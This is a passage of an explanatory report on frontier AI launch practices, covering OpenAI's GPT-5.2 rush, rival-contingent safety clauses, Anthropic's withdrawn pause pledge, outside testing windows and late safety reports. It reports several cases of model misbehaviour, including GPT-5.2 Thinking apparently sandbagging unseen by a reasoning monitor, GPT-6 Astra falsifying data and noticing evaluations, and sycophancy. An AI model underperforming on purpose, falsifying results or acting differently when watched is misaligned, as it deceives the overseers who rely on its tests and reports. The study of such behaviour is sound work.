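| Treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch | Unclear, since a blocked launch might never become public |
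| Give expert testers' judgement more weight | Unclear for the same reason |
| Improve A/B tests | Done at least in part; OpenAI now looks for harmful replies as well as satisfied users |
| Offer some users an early "alpha" version | No mention in the release notes up to May 2026 |
| Announce even small updates | Mostly done |
| List known limitations with each update | Done for two updates in June 2025, then apparently dropped |

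OpenAI is now much more open about small changes. In March 2026 it announced an update that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In February it admitted that it had accidentally shortened one model's thinking time for several weeks. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content that might break its rules.

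OpenAI has also added tests for harms that it barely measured in April 2025. In October 2025 it reported that an update to GPT-5, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. For GPT-5.1, it published measurements from live use along with results from difficult test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

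It is harder to tell whether anyone at OpenAI can now stop a popular update. Internal records could show this, and in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The best public evidence so far comes from August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models again. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user presses the model about self-harm over a long conversation. The previous version gave acceptable replies 96.7% of the time and the main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 90.1% of the time, so the rate of unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm during online experiments with real users.

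This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025. OpenAI had tested for harmful replies as well as user satisfaction, and it published the bad result. The test was deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on it than the version released in May. But OpenAI had again given encouraging results from users more weight than a warning from its own testing. It promised to keep monitoring after the launch and to find out why the user results and its tests differed.

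## GPT-5.2, December 2025: what companies do when a rival moves first

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 29 days after GPT-5.1 and ten days after Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Google's product was already on the market, whereas OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out in 2022 in response to a rumour. By the time of the GPT-5.2 release, OpenAI also had a written policy on how a careless competitor might change OpenAI's own safety requirements. Anthropic adopted a different policy in February 2026.

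### From code orange to code red

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that he told staff OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. One of the goals he circulated was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The April update had shown that flattery, like good answers, can increase daily users.

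Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November and added it to its search engine the same day. The Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT was still far ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users and over four times as many website visits in November, but its visits had fallen since October. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report these figures in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking told them that Altman saw new competitors as a "pandemic" to be fought before any gained traction.

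On 1 December, Altman sent staff the code red memo, three years after Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish the memo, so the details come from leaks. It called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), the memo also promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. GPT-5.2 came out that week, on 11 December.

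### Did Google set the date?

Shortly before the launch, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and had brought the release forward because of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, gave a different account on the record. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Business customers, including Notion and Shopify, had been trying it for "several weeks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, took this to mean that OpenAI had finished the model before the memo.

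Simo was probably right about the memo, since it already announced a launch for the following week. But OpenAI could have chosen that week in response to Gemini 3, which had come out about two weeks before the memo. Simo also said that GPT-5.2 was not a direct response to Gemini 3. That is clearly true of the model, since no company builds one in three weeks, but it could be false of the launch date. Her statement and the press reports are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear.

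If The Verge was right that the launch was originally planned for later in December, OpenAI moved it up by at most about three weeks. The employees in the Journal's report wanted to improve the model, and neither report described anyone asking for more safety tests. There is fairly good evidence that competition hurried the launch, but little evidence that it cut a particular test short.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so the gap between releases fell from 97 days to 29. Shorter gaps limit how much a company can learn from one release before the next, though they don't measure testing time, because a company can work on several versions at once. If customers had GPT-5.2 three weeks before its launch, OpenAI had a working version about eight days after the public first used GPT-5.1. Public experience with GPT-5.1 can then have done little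 to shape GPT-5.2, which weakens the case for iterative deployment at this speed.

### The safety tests for GPT-5.2

OpenAI largely reused the safeguards it had built for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It treated GPT-5.2 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. This approach was both cautious and quick, because OpenAI could launch the model without first settling whether it had crossed the threshold.

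The tests covered harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts, health advice, deception, bias and the three catastrophic risks in OpenAI's framework. Two external evaluators took part. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 83% of the company's challenges on finding and exploiting software flaws, and completed all of its simulated network attacks. Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal of its own. Apollo found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable with other recent models, though possibly more aware that it was being tested. OpenAI did not give the dates of either evaluation.

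Cybersecurity was the closest call among the catastrophic risks. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved on a set of hacking exercises from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. But OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High. The model completed six of nine attack scenarios on simulated networks, one fewer than Codex-Max. That result supports the rating, although OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected real one.

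The company also launched GPT-5.2 with several weaknesses it knew about:

- The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI put part of the drop down to faulty grading and said it would investigate the rest for future updates.
- Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI added safeguards outside the model, but its system for recognising users under 18 was still in the early stages of rollout.
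- The slower version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was more willing than earlier models to answer questions about an image that was missing. OpenAI attributed this partly to prompts that demanded an answer in a strict format.

In a sample of conversations from A/B tests before the release, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. Both versions of GPT-5.2 also did better than their predecessors on difficult conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had been weaker. A later launch would have left people having such conversations with a worse model for more weeks.

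One test suggests that OpenAI had tightened its launch process since the spring. The test involved self-harm and images. Staff examined the failures by hand, attributed them to the automated grader, and concluded that the model met "safety launch requirements", so the test seems to have had a pass mark. But OpenAI listed no test for sycophancy, seven months after promising to make one part of every launch.

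On 24 April 2026, 19 weeks after the release, OpenAI added another result, on whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written-out reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. In some cases it appeared to underperform on purpose without any sign of this in its reasoning. The evaluation was published only in December 2025, so a launch two weeks later would probably also have gone ahead without the result.

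### The products that had to wait

As part of the code red, Altman also postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a personal assistant, according to a Wall Street Journal report on his memo cited in TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks and end with a second big product update in late January. Kahn and colleagues noted that advertising and shopping were among the products OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. The company had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude.

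Competition can therefore narrow a company's work as well as speed it up. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Fortune that the company had been getting distracted and that the new focus was good for the team. The narrower focus may also have helped safety, because an agent that spends a user's money can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot, and the agent's developers now had more time.

But Altman chose what to postpone based on what would help ChatGPT compete with Gemini. The reported priorities for the surge were personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer. Personalisation carried a known risk, because OpenAI had found earlier that year that ChatGPT's memory of its users could make sycophancy worse.

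### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The pressure in December affected dates and priorities, and OpenAI has no public rules on either. It does have a rule about competitors and catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of this rule, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

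Unlike the announcement, the framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only in the capability area concerned, so a rival's lax protection against biological misuse would not justify weaker protection against cyberattack. Besides confirming the facts and announcing the change, OpenAI must avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk and must share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival.

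OpenAI could loosen its safeguards, remain more protective than a rival, and still make the world more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the rival's model gives 10% of would-be attackers the help they need, and OpenAI's loosened safeguards raise its own model's share from 1% to 5%. If every attacker uses only the weaker model, 10% succeed before and after the change. But some may try both models. If success with one is independent of success with the other, the share of those who do and succeed rises from 10.9% to 14.5%.

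Competitors' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a second way, which has attracted less attention. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" as part of its ordinary review of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes public evidence of how well other companies protect their models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight it gave the comparison, so a rival's conduct could influence a decision without anyone invoking the formal clause.

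For GPT-5.2, OpenAI applied the same biological safeguards as for GPT-5, and it did not cite Google's conduct as a reason to relax them.

The framework dates from April 2025 and is becoming outdated. In it, OpenAI said it expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, but still referred readers to the 2025 version. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A revision could keep, tighten or drop the clause.

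### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, in September 2023. As quoted by PC Gamer, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. This promise is an example of what the CSET paper on costly signals calls tying hands.

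Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new version avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, explains the reasoning more fully. In the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If the careful ones stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely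 enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
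| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety measures, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" only if they could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably responsible for doubling the pace of progress in the field. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger the first two commitments unless it also met that test, but Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections against such misuse.

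The table's two promises to delay also don't apply if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when competition is fiercest. A revision in April 2026 clarified that Anthropic might pause anyway, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this doesn't commit the company to pausing.

Anthropic has mostly replaced the old promise with duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others pose similar risks, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what the company has done to press for regulation. When that comparison plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive's approval is not enough, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.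 OpenAI's framework has no such extra approval step for relaxing a requirement because of a rival.

OpenAI's policy sets a stricter burden of proof. OpenAI needs confirmed evidence about a rival before it can lower its own standard, while Anthropic is bound to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that such evidence is hard to get, and its policy leaves it free to continue without it.

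The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asked how far this amounted to breaking promises. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments and argued for the change, considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Dropping a promise openly before a crisis is arguably better than breaking it during one. But this promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it while that pressure was still only a forecast.

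### Should one company's caution depend on another's?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This was looser than OpenAI's clause and listed no conditions that had to be met first. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive has since suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, a concern he shares with Anthropic's chief executive.

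The best argument for such clauses is that attackers can choose their tools. If a weakly protected model is already available, a second company that holds back an equally capable one may prevent very little harm. It also gives up revenue, researchers and influence over regulation. A conditional promise can also encourage safety, because a company that knows its rivals will match its safeguards has less to lose by adopting them. Anthropic hopes its commitments will work this way, which resembles the conditional strategies that economists study in models of races.

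One company's exception could lead others to make their own. Suppose the least careful company releases a model with poor safeguards. A second company relaxes its safeguards to a level slightly above that, and a third, which had been comparing itself with the second, then does the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would keep it above the least careful company, but every other company could still end up only slightly above that level. Companies may also misjudge one another, as OpenAI probably misjudged Anthropic in 2022.

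Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave a similar warning in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively over time. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%, before it dropped its promise to pause. The scores measure written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

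Legislation may make vague policies more attractive. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations will be harder to prove against a company that has reserved the right to change its safeguards when a rival behaves badly.

The argument for matching a rival's lower standard is much weaker for the harm that chatbots do to ordinary users. An attacker may look for the least protected model, but a person in distress usually talks to the chatbot they already use. If ChatGPT encourages that person's delusions, an equally bad chatbot elsewhere does not reduce the harm. OpenAI could reply that an overcautious ChatGPT would drive people to something worse, and Turley's warning in October that users were not warming to the safer version lends this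 some support. To rely on that argument, though, the company would need to show that enough people were leaving for less safe products. Its framework would not require it to show this, because the framework's conditions apply only to catastrophic harm.

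## How many days testers get, and when safety reports appear

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just days" to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with months previously. Five days later the company released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Companies and external evaluators have since published enough dates to check that account. Short testing windows are common, but they have not shrunk steadily, and testers face other limits besides the number of days.

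### What eight people told the newspaper

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI's own staff and outside groups had less time and fewer resources for testing than before, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who knew how OpenAI was testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The sources attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

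The most concrete evidence that testing time matters comes from GPT-4. A person familiar with its testing said that testers found dangerous abilities only after two months, so a team with a week would have missed them. But in 2022 nobody had ready-made tests for a model like GPT-4, so the team probably spent some of those two months working out what to look for, and later testers could start from what it had learned. The newspaper's comparison of six months for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 also overstates the difference, because OpenAI spent part of the six months on further training.

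Two of the complaints were about method more than time. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models to find out how much they could help a determined attacker, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also run some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training finished, instead of on the model it released. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

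OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. When Obsolete, an online publication, later asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised four days after the story appeared.

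The point about automation is partly fair. A computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model overnight, but automation cannot do much to speed up a laboratory study or the invention of a test for a new kind of behaviour. The assurance about checkpoints is weaker. Two weeks after the story, OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The update came from a few late changes to a model the company knew well.

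The "just days" description also didn't fit every tester. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for about three weeks. Other groups may have started much later, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some had less than a week.

### The windows on record

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing windows that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so an entry could be wrong, but nearly all quote a system card or an evaluator's report. Other sources confirm several entries. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave the same dates for GPT-5.5 in its own report. METR wrote that it had received GPT-4.5 a week before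 release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also puts the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the length of one outside evaluation of an autumn 2026 model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that another such evaluation did not take place. Two of the testers below, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies.

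| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
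| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
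| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK institute | None |

Most of these testing periods lasted about a week or less. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models shrank after Opus 4.5, but three or four releases are too few to call a trend. Mythos 5.1 may not belong in the sequence, because Anthropic had opened it only to selected American organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly explained why the institute was left out. Some outsiders had access to the model, since Anthropic mentioned an incident during a partner's external testing of it.

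These windows are not a fair sample either. Many developers never say how long their outside testers had, and the only entry for Google in miclchen's list is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Evaluators often mention a short window as a caveat to their own results, which might make short windows more likely to be reported, though companies have more reason to advertise long ones.

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some testers complained that their testing time had recently been cut from weeks to days. That fits the record if they were comparing it with the unusually long testing periods of 2025. Based on the available dates, outside testers lost much of their testing time between GPT-4 and late 2024, regained some of it in 2025, and lost it again in 2026.

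### Calendar days, working days and depth of access

Even for a single release, the length of the testing window depends on what is counted. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August. It evaluated the model for about three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days of work and METR reported three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming.

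The six days at the end deserve more attention than they usually get, because a test can block a release only if someone has time to read the result and change the plan. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and then proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under this standard, developers would state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. Very few of the dates on record show how long that was.

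Even with a week of access, testers sometimes can't use the model much. Axios reported that several groups often share one connection with a cap on requests, so they use up their requests before the testing period ends.

Depth of access is a separate matter again. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With *black-box* access, testers send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes with its written-out reasoning.
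- With *grey-box* access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- With *white-box* access, they can examine all of its internals and train it further themselves.

Testers who know what the company has already tried can avoid repeating it. Better information and access can sometimes make up for a shortage of time. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, so the testers did not have to spend time getting around them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside groups trying to evaluate the public version of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 found that it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. More time would not have let those groups measure what the underlying model could do.

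Testers can lose some independence when they get deeper access. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information about GPT-5 on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve METR's report. METR said no other report on its website had required such approval. More generally, OpenAI's published contract terms treat an unreleased model's output as confidential, so an evaluator that finds something alarming before launch can tell the company but cannot warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

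Evaluators are in a weak position to ask for better terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

### What cannot be done in a week

Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-5.2 for scheming, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so it might behave differently outside tests. Apollo thought it would need new experiments to find out, and expected them to take "a significant amount of time".

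Apollo assessed GPT-6 Astra over three days before the model's release that September. On two of those days, it could send very large numbers of requests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Behaviour this rare is easy to miss without many test runs, so two days with a fast connection can reveal more than two weeks with a slow one. At a true rate of 0.17%, a tester limited to 100 runs has only about a 16% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16). The chance rises to about 82% with 1,000 runs, and with 10,000 it is practically certain.

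Still, running the tests many times did not establish whether Astra could be trusted. In 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed this awareness so often and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Repeating a test 10,000 times is much quicker than building one that the model does not recognise as a test, and Apollo had said in January that it lacked the time to build such tests.

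Testers may also not get to check a developer's fixes before launch. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the UK institute needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that worked across many forbidden requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute was unable to verify the final safeguards itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lack of time may not have been the cause, but the case shows that the testing period must be long enough to find a fault, fix it and test the repair.

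A deadline can limit a review before it begins. When OpenAI asked for advice on its tests of the downloadable model gpt-oss, it counted a recommendation as within scope only if the company could carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, METR (2025) reported. METR made 17 recommendations, but even a good proposal for a two-month study would have been out of scope.

A chatbot's effects on its users' lives are even harder to measure in a week. The experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily ran for four weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. Of the outside testing periods in the table, only METR's with GPT-5 was long enough to repeat it, and METR was looking for catastrophic risks. Companies would have to run such studies on earlier versions or continue them after launch.

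Some evaluators would rather start testing earlier than ask for more time before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a dangerous model could do damage while its developer was still training or testing it. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Earlier access would also ease some of the pressure on the release date. But nearly all the harm from flattery, or from bad advice to someone in distress, still begins at release, and for those problems the finished version matters most.

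### Europe's 20 business days

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most systemic risks and for most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number for substantially new systems. Of the testing periods above, only METR's access to GPT-5 was that long, with exactly 20 weekdays from 10 July to the day before launch. Apollo had three days with Astra, less than a sixth of the 20 days.

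A three-day window does not in itself break the law. The code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

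The 20-day figure also applies only to "most" evaluations, so a company could argue that a minor update needs less time, or that a tester reusing a finished set of questions does. Those arguments would often be reasonable, but they would be harder to make for Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, which it released a month after the Commission's powers took effect. Other groups also tested Astra, including SecureBio and the security company Irregular. OpenAI gave no dates for their work, so one of them may have had the full 20 days.

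Charnock and colleagues found the code similarly vague about the depth of access, since it calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update and that white-box access might suit a model with much greater ability than its predecessor. If regulators adopted that idea, the amount of testing would depend on how much a model had changed and not on how soon its developer wanted to launch it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up staff time at the developer and could interfere with its release schedule.

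### Reports that came after the model

Outsiders usually learn about safety testing from a model's system card, but in 2025 two large developers released leading models without one. No US law required them to publish anything, as former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained in the Financial Times report that April.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its app within days. It published a model card three weeks after the release, on 16 April, and a fuller technical report in June. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card once the model was generally available. She said the company had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international summit in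 Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Anyone with the Gemini app could use this model, so Doshi's explanation is less convincing than it would be for a trial with a few hundred invited people. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023, and OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview, so such labels don't reliably indicate how many people will use a product.

Elon Musk's xAI took longer, publishing the model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, six weeks after it released the model on 9 July. The day before the release, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. He worked for a competitor, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the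 company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not explain in that response why it had withheld the results.

Until a company publishes its safety report, people outside the company cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or was released without them. xAI published its report on Grok 4 after subscribers had been using the model for 42 days. A late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor, because Google and xAI may have finished testing before launch and been slow to write up the results.

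OpenAI has also sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. It released its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 and the system card more than three weeks later. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

### What California requires at launch

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has made such delays risky since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators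 were involved. The developer can put all this in an ordinary system card. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Google could not easily repeat its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro under SB 53, which counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but this would be hard to defend for a free app with hundreds of millions of users.

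It is harder to say what counts as a new or substantially modified model. In March 2026 OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro. For GPT-5, the company had reasoned that Pro was the same model using more computing power on each answer, so tests of the ordinary version were a strong proxy. They probably are for tone and refusals, but they are a less reliable guide to dangerous abilities, because the extra computing power is meant to help the model solve harder problems.

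SB 53 sets no minimum testing window and does not require outside evaluators. A developer that gave outside testers three days, or used none, could comply by reporting that accurately. The required assessments cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company could therefore meet this part of the law without testing whether its chatbot flatters people or how it answers someone who is suicidal, although OpenAI and others publish some results on both.

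A launch-day deadline also puts pressure on the people writing the report. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Six days later it added detail about what the alignment tests could not establish, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's health advice scores because it had misconfigured the tests.

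## Models held back in 2026: restricted access, government review and delays

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. It immediately explained that the model had become much better at hacking, whereas it had not explained why it held back Claude in 2022 until a rival had launched. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government had between them limited or delayed several more models. Some had not yet been released, two were already on the market, and one was a model Anthropic had not begun to train.

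### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. An attacker can use a software flaw only until someone repairs it, so defenders who get the model first have a head start. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019 had mainly given researchers time to study the model, whereas Project Glasswing was also meant to make likely targets harder to attack.

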